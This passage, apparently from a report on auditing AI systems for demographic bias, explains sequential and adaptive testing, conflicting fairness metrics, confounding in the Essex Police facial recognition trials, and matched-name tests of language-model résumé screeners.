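Holm's method also compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 10. It passes, so the tester compares the next with 0.05 / 9, or about 0.0056, and it passes too. The third is not below 0.05 / 8, or 0.00625, so the tester stops and reports two gaps. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to explain.

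Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 730 people per group instead of 430. This is a good reason to name a few important comparisons in advance and label the rest as exploratory.

When a system must pass an equivalence test for every group, adding groups makes a fair system more likely to fail. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a system with an unfair gap for even one group has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But a perfectly fair system with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass all of them only 11% of the time. The tester therefore has to make each group's sample large enough that a fair system nearly always passes that group's test.

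### Adaptive sampling

Testers can save effort by using early results to decide which cases to test next. Suppose a system's error rate is about 2% in one group and 20% in another. The second estimate is much less certain, so the tester should use more of the remaining tests on the second group. The best split of 1,000 tests is about 260 and 740, which estimates the gap as precisely as 1,230 tests split equally.

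Researchers report far larger reductions in the number of queries for language models, where a tester can choose from a pool of texts. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes choosing each new query according to the answers so far. One version of the method considers several models that could explain those answers, then submits a text on which the models differ. The researchers tested the method on a hate speech classifier that they had biased by reversing the labels on comments about marginalized groups. It estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 to 256 queries, compared with several thousand for stratified sampling.

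The bias in that experiment was severe and systematic, so a model could learn to predict it from a few examples. A tester looking for a subtle gap in a commercial product shouldn't expect the same savings. Such savings are even less likely with face cameras, because the tester has to recruit and pay each person before learning how the software handles that person's face.

As with stratified sampling, the tester has to weight the results, which here means recording each case's chance of selection along the way.

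### Stopping early

A tester can also save effort by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but the standard formulas are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who checks for significance after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, has about a 19% chance of reporting a gap in a fair system.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that remains valid however often the tester checks it. They describe it as a game played by someone who suspects that the system is unfair:

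1. The bettor starts with $1.
2. Before each round, the bettor uses past results to choose a stake *λ* between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive stake is a bet that group B has more errors than group A, and a negative stake is a bet on the opposite.
3. The tester runs the system on one random person from each group and records 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.
4. The bettor's money is multiplied by 1 + *λ* × (B's result − A's result).
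5. If the total reaches $20, the tester stops and declares the system unfair. Otherwise the next round begins.

With a stake of 0.4, for example, the bettor's money grows by 40% if only the person from group B gets an error and shrinks by 40% if only the person from group A does. It stays the same if both or neither get an error.

If the two groups have equal error rates, no stake makes money on average. Ville's inequality, a 1939 theorem, states that a player who can't go into debt in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The chance of declaring a fair system unfair is therefore at most 5%, even if the tester looks at the total after every round and never sets an end date. A significance level of 1% would require a target of $100.

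If the system is unfair, a good bettor's money tends to grow exponentially. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the best constant stake is about 0.36, and it takes roughly 330 rounds on average to reach $20. A real test takes longer because the bettor has to learn the best stake. When the gap is exactly the size the tester planned for, a betting test may well need more people than a fixed test, which needs 430 per group. The betting test saves the most people when the gap is larger than expected.

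If the money for testing runs out first, Chugg and colleagues allow one last step. The tester draws a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 20, and declares the system unfair if the bettor has at least that many dollars. If the bettor has $8, there is a 40% chance that the system is declared unfair. This step is statistically valid, but it would be awkward to explain to a company whose system failed because of a random number.

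The researchers compared the betting test with a conventional test repeated on successive batches of credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the conventional test was occasionally faster, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. Halving its significance level with each batch fixed the false alarm problem on stable data but made it slower than the betting test in most cases. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, so it is suitable for monitoring a system that receives updates.

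The test can also allow for a tolerance, so that it detects only gaps larger than a chosen size. The bettor splits the starting money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and can expect to profit in a game only if the gap in that direction exceeds the tolerance. The closer a gap above the tolerance is to it, the longer the test takes to detect the gap.

A bettor's failure to make money doesn't show that the system is fair, for the same reason that a nonsignificant result doesn't. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that can end in a pass, a fail or no verdict. After each query, the test compares how well the data fit two explanations, the best one that assumes a gap above the tolerance and the best one that assumes a gap below it. The tester stops when one fits much better than the other or the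 query budget runs out.

In their experiments, systems with gaps close to the tolerance often got no verdict. Comparing error rates among people who should have received a yes also took more queries than comparing overall approval rates, partly because fewer cases counted. Seeing the system's scores as well as its decisions sometimes reduced the number of queries, but helped little near the tolerance. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact error guarantees for their stopping rules, whereas Chugg and colleagues prove theirs. A regulator who has to defend a finding in court would probably prefer the betting test.

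### When summary figures disagree

Even with enough people, the verdict can depend on how the tester summarizes the results. Consider three systems tested on the same two groups:

| System | Errors, group 1 | Errors, group 2 | Difference | Ratio | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 3% | 2.5 points | 6.0 | 3% |
| B | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 1.5 | 6% |
| C | 12% | 15% | 3 points | 1.25 | 15% |

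System B has the smallest difference, C has the smallest ratio, and A has the lowest error rate in its worst group. Both groups would be better off with A than with either of the others. A buyer who looked only at the ratio would choose C, which makes five times as many errors as A in group 2.

Chance inflates the measured error rate of the worst group. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 5% and the tester examines 100 people from each, the worst group will show an error rate of about 8.6% on average and the best about 2%. The tester could easily report a fourfold gap between groups that have the same true error rate.

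Face recognition researchers have tried to combine the rates of false matches and missed matches in all groups into one score. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes two well-known attempts. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) uses the largest differences between groups in each kind of error. GARBE, from *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022), uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, so it responds to relative differences.

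The two can easily contradict each other. In this example, both scores give equal weight to the two kinds of error:

| System | False matches in two groups | Missed matches in two groups | FDR (higher is fairer) | GARBE (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.01% and 0.10% | 2% and 2% | 0.99955 | 0.41 |
| Y | 0.05% and 0.05% | 2% and 4% | 0.99 | 0.17 |

X scores better on FDR because a gap of 0.09 points in false matches is much smaller than a gap of 2 points in missed matches. Y scores better on GARBE because X makes ten times as many false matches in one group as in the other. The better choice depends on whether a false match leads to a second look at a passport or to an arrest, and neither formula accounts for that difference.

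*When fairness metrics disagree*, a study by the testing company Fime and academic partners, compares 19 fairness metrics under varied real-world conditions. It finds that the metrics can lead to different conclusions and that the right metric depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, presents the study as evidence that no single metric is reliable. The international standard for these tests doesn't prescribe a single metric. It calls for differences and ratios between groups, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*.

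The choice of threshold can hide a gap between groups even before anyone summarizes the results. A widely used research protocol sets a separate threshold for each ethnic group and then measures how much accuracy varies between them. *DenseFace* (2026) objects that real systems can rarely use separate thresholds. The standard recommends one threshold for everybody, and *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that separate thresholds make the results look fairer than they are.

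Summaries that average over all thresholds can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) compares two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace. FaceNet has the better average, 0.985 against 0.979. But ArcFace is the better choice for an operator who uses a strict threshold that allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons. At that threshold, ArcFace recognizes 92.2% of genuine matches and FaceNet recognizes 91.4%.

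It is best for testers to choose the main summary in advance, as with the definition of bias. If they also publish the number of people, trials and errors in each group, readers who prefer another summary can calculate it.

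## How much do the setting and conditions matter?

A test with enough people in each group can still mislead if the groups use the system under different conditions. Face recognition software, for example, depends on the quality of the camera image, which many conditions can reduce. Dim light makes an image noisy. When someone stands in front of a bright window, automatic exposure darkens the face, which usually removes more detail from dark skin than from light skin. Direct sun can wash out light skin. A turned head hides features visible from the front. A face farther from the camera takes up fewer pixels, tall people can block shorter ones, and old phones take blurrier pictures of everyone.

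### When conditions look like bias

Suppose a tester films group A mostly at noon and group B mostly in the evening, and the software has the same error rates for both:

| Group | Errors in good light | Errors in poor light | Share filmed in good light | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 20% | 17% |

The light causes the entire measured gap of 9 percentage points. This is *confounding*, which occurs when something that affects the result also differs between the groups. If the tester tossed a coin to decide when to film each participant, about half of each group would get each kind of light, and both error rates would be close to 12.5%.

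Confounding can also hide a gap. Suppose the software's true error rates for group B are 10% in good light and 25% in poor light, both higher than group A's. If the tester films 80% of group B but only 20% of group A in good light, the measured error rate is 13% for B and 17% for A.

A tester who has recorded the lighting can compare the groups under each kind of light, as long as enough people from both groups were tested under each. This works only for recorded conditions. Random assignment also balances unrecorded ones, such as a dirty lens or a passing crowd, on average.

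Random assignment also helps a tester find gaps that exist only in some conditions. Suppose the error rates are 5% for both group A and group B in good light, but 20% for A and 30% for B in poor light. A test with half the cases in each light would show an average gap of 5 points. The gap would be 1 point where only a tenth of real use happens in poor light, and might be 8 points in a nightclub district. The tester should therefore publish the result for each condition and weight the average by how common the conditions are in use. Showing that a gap differs between two conditions takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gap of the same size. Testing each participant in every condition, in random order, helps because each person then serves as their own comparison.

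Sometimes the tester shouldn't equalize conditions. If one group tends to own older phones, lending everyone the same phone shows how the software handles their faces, but not how often it rejects them on their own phones.

The precedent for randomizing conditions is *ObjectNet* (2019), a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published to test software that names what is in a picture. Earlier test sets came from the web, where people tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a dining room, so a model could score well by relying on these habits. For ObjectNet, paid workers photographed objects in their own homes, and the researchers chose at random which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. Models trained on ImageNet, the standard web collection, lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet.

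Randomized conditions may not account for the whole drop, because the two collections differ in other ways. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, recovered part of the loss by cropping each picture to the object. Comparisons within ObjectNet avoid this problem. The chairs photographed on their backs were chosen at random, so if models do worse on them, the position is the reason. A tester could likewise randomize each participant's day, camera and direction of approach.

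### Replaying a recorded crowd

Tests of police cameras have been less controlled. Two research teams have tested the live face recognition software that police in Essex, a county east of London, use on street cameras. Corsight supplies the software, and the force has always set the threshold at 55 on a scale of 100.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the software on the Equitability Study Dataset, the footage of 401 participants described in earlier sections. The laboratory collected the footage in 2022 to evaluate a different product for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, under a test strategy agreed that April (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). On the day of the walks, the team took a custody-style photograph of each participant, facing the camera in diffuse light against a plain gray background. The participants then joined the public on a busy street, and each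 walked past two cameras ten times. The team asked them to walk normally, without looking down at their phones or bunching up, but allowed them to wear hats and sunglasses.

The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody images of some 116,000 people to fill the watchlist, with roughly 30,000 images for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. The National Physical Laboratory ran the recorded video through Corsight's software against two watchlists. One included the participants' photographs, so the software should have recognized them on every walk. The other left them out, so any alert on a participant was false. The laboratory kept every match that scored 35 or more so it could calculate results for any higher threshold.

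Replaying the same footage tests every product and threshold on the same faces in the same light, so the weather can't explain a difference between products. But it doesn't correct for conditions that differed between groups on the day of filming.

At threshold 55, the software recognized participants on 89.3% of walks. The best filming day, with 93%, was at Piccadilly Circus, and the variation between days was statistically significant. Location can't be the whole explanation, because the rates on the three Oxford Street days were 84%, 91% and 85%. The weather was bright and sunny on all five days. Crowding doesn't explain the 84% day either, because it had the smallest crowd of the three, about 3,400 people an hour compared with 4,400 and 4,750. The angle of the sun, the position of the cameras or the mix of participants might explain the variation.

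This variation matters for the ethnic comparison because Black attendance was highest on the day at Piccadilly Circus. The recognition rate was 93.3% that day and about 87.3% on the other four days combined. If half of the Black participants but only a quarter of the White ones had come that day, the day alone would have given Black participants a 1.5-point advantage, compared with the 3.2 points measured. Comparing the groups within each day would have removed much of this problem, but the laboratory's report doesn't include that comparison.

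### A field test in Chelmsford

In February 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge tested the system in the street by sending 188 paid actors past working cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, Essex. Essex Police's *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists the researchers' questions: how often the system recognizes people on the watchlist, how often it flags people who aren't, whether either rate differs by age, sex or ethnicity, and whether anything covering the face is associated with the differences. The force published the researchers' report, by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, in March 2026 along with the laboratory's.

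| At threshold 55 | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Setting | Live police vans, Chelmsford, February | Recorded video, London and Cardiff, July and August |
| Listed people found | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black and White participants | About 10 points higher for Black participants | 90.8% and 87.6% |
| Ethnic difference significant? | Yes | No |
| Highest and lowest group | Not compared here | Black men 94%, White men 86% |

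The Cambridge recognition rate comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, and the 10-point gap comes from Jennings, the detective superintendent who wrote the impact assessment. In Chelmsford, the system also found men more often than women.

The Cambridge test, like the laboratory's, doesn't appear to have randomized the conditions. The force's descriptions of it don't mention randomly assigning participants to times, routes or face coverings.

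### Why the results differ

Nobody has publicly explained why the recognition rates are 39 points apart. In November 2025, an independent committee that advises Essex's public services on data projects suggested that the force bring the two teams together to investigate the gap, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force's later statements don't mention an explanation.

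Several differences probably favored the laboratory. Its reference photographs were sharp, frontal and taken the same day, whereas a real watchlist includes old pictures and snapshots from relatives. February light in England is weaker than July light. The cameras, their positions and their settings also differed, and the software versions may have too. Watchlist size probably matters little, because a longer list mainly adds false alerts.

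Essex Police chose the software partly because of an even better result that the supplier had given them. In a 2022 trial by the US Department of Homeland Security, Corsight's software identified 99.8% of people, and more than 99.3% in every skin tone group. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that such scores don't carry over to real settings. The fall from 99.8% to 89% and then 51% fits that argument, though these may not have been the same versions of the software. The Chelmsford figure is the most relevant for a force that wants to know how well the software will work in its own vans, even though it comes from one town in one month.

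The effect of the setting is nearly four times as large as the ethnic gap in Chelmsford. If conditions had varied as much within the Chelmsford test as between the two tests, they could have produced a 10-point gap without any ethnic bias. This would have required the share of walks in good conditions to be 26 percentage points higher for Black participants than for White ones. Conditions probably varied less within one test, so the imbalance would have had to be larger.

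The two tests' results on ethnicity are also more similar than their headlines suggest. In the laboratory's test, the software recognized Black participants 9.9 times for every miss and White participants 7.1 times, so the odds of recognition were 1.4 times as high for Black participants. Rates of 58% and 48% would fit the Cambridge results, and would make the odds 1.5 times as high for Black participants. When a system recognizes nearly everyone, the gap in percentage points can only be small. In harder conditions, more faces score close to the threshold, so the same small difference in scores changes more outcomes.

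The non-significant result at threshold 55 also needs careful interpretation. The laboratory found the same 3.2-point advantage for Black participants at threshold 40, where it was significant (*p* = 0.043) because results varied less from person to person.

The laboratory used a single test of whether the six combinations of ethnicity and sex varied more than chance would explain, and got a p-value of 0.15. Such a test can miss one unusual pair. Black men and White men differ by 7.8 points, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 2.5 points for that difference. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is just small enough to survive a Bonferroni correction for all 15 possible pairs. Uneven attendance on different days may still explain part of the difference.

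The Cambridge gap could be less certain than it looks. The 188 actors produced 2,251 observations, about 12 each. If the researchers treated these as independent, they overstated the precision of their result. If observations of the same actor had a correlation of 0.3, a 10-point gap between Black actors and everyone else would be borderline significant, even if every observation counted toward the recognition rate.

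### Who triggered the false alerts

The Cambridge researchers recorded six false alerts. Four were on Black participants, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations (23.8%). According to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, the researchers wrote that this imbalance was unlikely to be due to chance alone, but called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

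A simple calculation seems to support them. If each false alert independently had a 23.8% chance of falling on a Black participant, the probability of four or more out of six would be

15 × 0.238⁴ × 0.762² + 6 × 0.238⁵ × 0.762 + 0.238⁶ ≈ 0.032

or about 3%. But the alerts are independent only if they came from six different people. Suppose two Black participants triggered two alerts each and two other people triggered one each. The relevant question is then how often at least two of four such people would be Black, and the answer is about 24%. If one Black participant triggered all four alerts and one other person triggered the remaining two, the probability is 42%. This kind of repetition is realistic, since three people triggered all seven false alerts in the laboratory's test at threshold 55. "Suggestive" is therefore a fair description, and "unlikely to be due to chance" holds only if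 the alerts came from several people.

The laboratory's results at lower thresholds are much stronger evidence:

| Threshold | False alerts, Black | False alerts, Asian | False alerts, White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| 50 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| 45 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 40 | 6.98% | 3.27% | 0.30% |

The differences are significant at 50 and below but not at 55. The groups fall in the same order at 55, but this adds little evidence because those seven alerts are also counted in the totals in the rows below. Essex Police nevertheless stated in *Live Facial Recognition* that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That statement omits the Cambridge remark and the laboratory's significant results at settings just below the one the force uses.

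These rates come from a watchlist of 180,000 faces, about 90 times as long as a typical Essex list, so false alerts in Essex should be far rarer. The ethnic makeup of the list also matters. A third of the laboratory's list was Black. Suppose the software only confuses people of the same ethnicity. If a force's list of the same length were 10% Black, the false alert rate for Black passersby would be 70% lower. If White faces made up the difference, the rate for White passersby would be higher. Essex Police don't routinely record the ethnic makeup of their watchlists, so nobody can make this adjustment for Essex.

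### Being found more often

A person wanted by the police may not want to be recognized, so a higher recognition rate is not necessarily better service for them. At recognition rates of 58% for Black people and 48% for White people, a wanted Black person who walked past the cameras would be about a fifth more likely to trigger an alert than a wanted White person. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that this difference called for further investigation. For victims, the problem is that the cameras miss a larger share of White offenders. Essex watchlists also include missing people at risk of harm, who benefit from a higher recognition rate. A fair assessment would therefore report the gap separately for wanted and missing people.

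If the software tends to give Black faces higher similarity scores, whether or not the match is right, a single threshold will produce both more correct alerts and more false ones for Black people. The laboratory's results for Black men are consistent with this, but those for Black women are not. The software recognized Black women slightly less often than average at threshold 55, yet they had the highest false alert rate. Wilding and Booth mention overtraining on Black faces as a possible cause, but neither test could establish that.

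Essex Police also checked what happened after alerts in past deployments and found no disparity between groups in stops or arrests. This check can't refute the Cambridge finding because it includes only people who triggered an alert, and so leaves out the White people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

### The pause and the restart

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on August 26, 2025. The public learned of the pause the following March, when the UK's data protection regulator published an audit. Essex Police attribute the pause to the Cambridge findings. Jennings gives the same reason but also writes that the force paused after three false alerts in nine days.

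Those alerts show how much the photograph on the watchlist matters. One came from a tiny image file that the system should have rejected. The force had blamed a low-resolution thumbnail for its first false alert in October 2024, and the supplier had changed the software to stop such images. Another came from a somewhat better picture and scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The last came from a large file showing a missing child in profile and scored 75.46. In the laboratory's test, which used frontal custody photographs, no false alert scored above 61. A force that relied on that test alone would have thought a threshold of 65 very safe, but it would still have had the false alert from the profile photograph.

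Essex Police (2026) attribute all three mistakes to poor image quality and say changed settings will prevent similar cases. The software now rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, and requires 60 pixels, up from 50, in the live image. These limits should help with blurred pictures. But a profile photograph can have enough pixels, so they may not prevent a repeat of the mistake with the highest confidence.

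After the Cambridge report, the supplier also changed the algorithm and told the force that it had reduced the ethnic disparity. The researchers had suggested a threshold below 55. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50 unless there was an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. He said the force could lower the threshold to 51, but that finding 1.7% more people might not justify a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

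The 0.23% must refer to the laboratory's 180,000-face watchlist, because with 18,000 faces, the total false alert rate at threshold 50 is only about 0.05%. On an Essex list of 2,000, the increase would be roughly one extra false alert per 39,000 people. Staying at 55 may still be reasonable, since very few passersby are on the list, and even a low error rate among the rest can produce more false alerts than extra people found. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, and the gain from lowering the threshold could be larger in conditions like Chelmsford's, where the system missed half of the listed people.

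The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that it had since scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and received 173 alerts. The laboratory's rates would predict about seven false alerts from that many faces with lists of the usual size, but that prediction is shaky because it rests on three people. The count of zero false matches is also uncertain, because officers intervened after only 143 of the alerts. An operator comparing two pictures may have been the only check on the other 30.

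False alert rates from live use also depend on how the force counts faces. The 76 deployments before the pause produced four false alerts. Jennings gives a total of 2,586,230 faces for those deployments, or about one false alert per 650,000 faces, while Essex Police give "more than 108,000", or about one per 27,000. The smaller total is probably a mistake, because a single deployment in October 2024 scanned 39,401 faces.

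None of the force's published accounts mention an independent retest of the updated software. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, before the pause, so its results probably apply to the old version. The claim that the update reduced the disparity therefore rests on the supplier's word. If the update also changed the scores, a threshold of 55 might no longer give the same balance of errors. Essex Police have had a similar problem before. According to Biometric Update, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that an earlier impact assessment had taken its threshold from the laboratory's test of another company's software.

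The ethics committee recommended a plan for regular testing of the algorithm. Jennings promises a quarterly review of alerts and their outcomes, but this would again leave out everyone the cameras missed. The laboratory could run the new version on the 2022 footage without recruiting anyone. The force would have to send volunteers past its vans again to learn whether the system still misses half of the listed people in an Essex street, and this time it could choose their days and routes at random.

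## How can a test change only a person's apparent group?

A test can't randomly assign a person's ethnicity or sex. For software that reads documents, a matched-pair test instead changes only a sign of group membership, usually the name. Economists developed this design by sending invented applications to real employers, and they call it a *correspondence test*.

### The experiment on human employers

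Most current audits of hiring software copy an experiment from 2001 and 2002. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés adapted from those of real job seekers. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh.

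To choose the names, the researchers searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names far more common in one group than in the other. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with that name. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black in the records, but many people didn't perceive them that way, so the researchers dropped both names.

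Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names.

### Running the test on an AI system

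The same design works for a résumé screener:

1. Draw base cases at random from the target population, such as last year's applications to the employer, and remove the names and contact details.
2. List several names for each group and check that people associate them with the intended group.
3. For each base case, pick one name from each list at random and make two otherwise identical versions.
4. Submit the versions separately, in random order, with the settings and instructions the employer uses.
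5. Compare the two results within each pair.

Mistakes in assigning names to applications can create a gap where none exists. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found such a mistake in part of their own audit. They were checking whether new instructions changed how language models rated job applications on a scale of 1 to 5. With one new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names averaged 3.43. But the assignment schedule had put the Black names on weaker applications, which had also scored about 0.4 points lower under the original wording. The gap disappeared once every application carried each group's names equally often.

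### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs to a screener that recommends either an interview or a rejection:

| | Black name: interview | Black name: rejection |
|---|---|---|
| White name: interview | 420 | 52 |
| White name: rejection | 28 | 500 |

The screener recommends 472 applicants with White names and 448 with Black names, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The 920 pairs in which both versions got the same result add nothing to this gap, so all the evidence of its direction is in the other 80. If the name made no difference, each of those 80 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether a split of 52 to 28 is too uneven for that. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

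χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (24 − 1)² / 80 ≈ 6.6

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 6.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 111 employers favored the White names and 46 favored the Black ones, which gives a value of 26. The other 1,166 employers treated the two groups equally, usually by calling nobody.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because the tester gives both names the same qualifications. If the tester had compared 1,000 applicants with White names to 1,000 different applicants with Black names and found the same rates, the p-value would have been 0.28. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power takes about 1,100 pairs, or about 6,800 applicants per group without pairing.

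### Fourteen models as recruiters

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer each applicant a phone interview. The table shows results for five of the models.

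| Model | Released | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12, favoring White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61, favoring Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01, favoring Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 0.14, not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.60, favoring Black names |

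None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favored White names. Nine significantly favored Black names, seven of them even after a Bonferroni correction. The results for sex are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence about the later generation is strong, but the evidence about the earlier one comes from a single model that approved 91% of all applicants, which no real recruiter would do.

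Testers should publish both counts, not only the gap, because a small gap can hide many differences. GPT-5.4-mini's answers differed in 1,775 pairs, or about one in 14, but the differences nearly canceled out. Neither group gained much on average, but an individual applicant could win or lose an interview when the name changed. The model may respond to particular names, or its answers may vary from one run to the next.

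### Realistic instructions

A model that passes a bias test with short, simple instructions can fail with the instructions an employer would write. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with about 110 real résumés from information technology. All their instructions told the model not to discriminate. With nothing else added, four open-weight models, which anyone can download, showed gaps of less than 2 points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

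Every gap that appeared favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same when they removed it. The gaps in the commercial models disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but came back when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

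Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent group changed. None of its written reasoning mentioned race or sex, so the reasoning did not help reveal the bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which describes an automated search for biases that models leave out of their reasoning, reports that Grok 4.1 Fast, by contrast, often speculated openly about applicants' backgrounds.

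The wording of the job advertisement can also affect bias. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language led models to favor non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led models to penalize them. To learn how its own screener behaves, an employer therefore has to test it with its own advertisements and instructions.

### Different decisions, different results

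The main part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit found no bias. They tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. They fixed their main test before collecting data, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisted shares of applicants with Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

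They also planted biases in some rankings to check that the audit could find them. The audit reliably detected shifts of 0.25 and 0.5 places in a ranking of four, but not shifts of 0.05 or 0.1. The result is good evidence that these models have no large bias when given short instructions. It is weaker evidence about the same models inside a company's hiring software, because Karvonen and Marks found the largest gaps with longer, more realistic instructions.

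Audits of salary estimates find the opposite gender bias from audits of callbacks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. One of the five was GPT-4o-mini, which had favored women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' test of callbacks.

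The two results may reflect different decisions, but Keita and colleagues also changed more than the applicant's apparent sex. They described male applicants with terms such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and female applicants with terms such as "empathetic" and "people manager". An employer could reasonably pay a technical lead more. The researchers therefore ran a second test on 300 résumés in which both versions had the same descriptions, so only the name, title and pronouns differed. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, three of the four tested still gave men higher pay. When they acted as senior experts, only one did. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original pay gap.

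*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave models descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patient's race and sex, using either a label or only a name. The second of its two studies covered 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every difference in the pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The results on opioids were less precise, and the first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

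### What else a name signals

A name also suggests social class. If parents with less education choose certain Black names more often, an employer who rejects Lakisha may be reacting to her presumed background as well as her race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records that listed the mother's education. They found little relationship between the social background associated with a name and its callback rate. Their check covered only human employers and a few dozen names, so testers of language models need to repeat it.

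Names also go in and out of fashion, so a name can suggest a person's age. Testers can control for this by choosing names from the same birth years, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with births from 1974 to 1979. But people with distinctive names are not typical of their group, so an effect measured with such names may be larger than the average member experiences.

Using many names limits the effect of any one name's peculiarities. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first and last names, and leaving out any one of them barely changed their results. Gao and colleagues drew names at random from long-established lists, but calculated their margins of error by resampling job advertisements, not names. Their margins therefore don't account for how the results might differ with other names.

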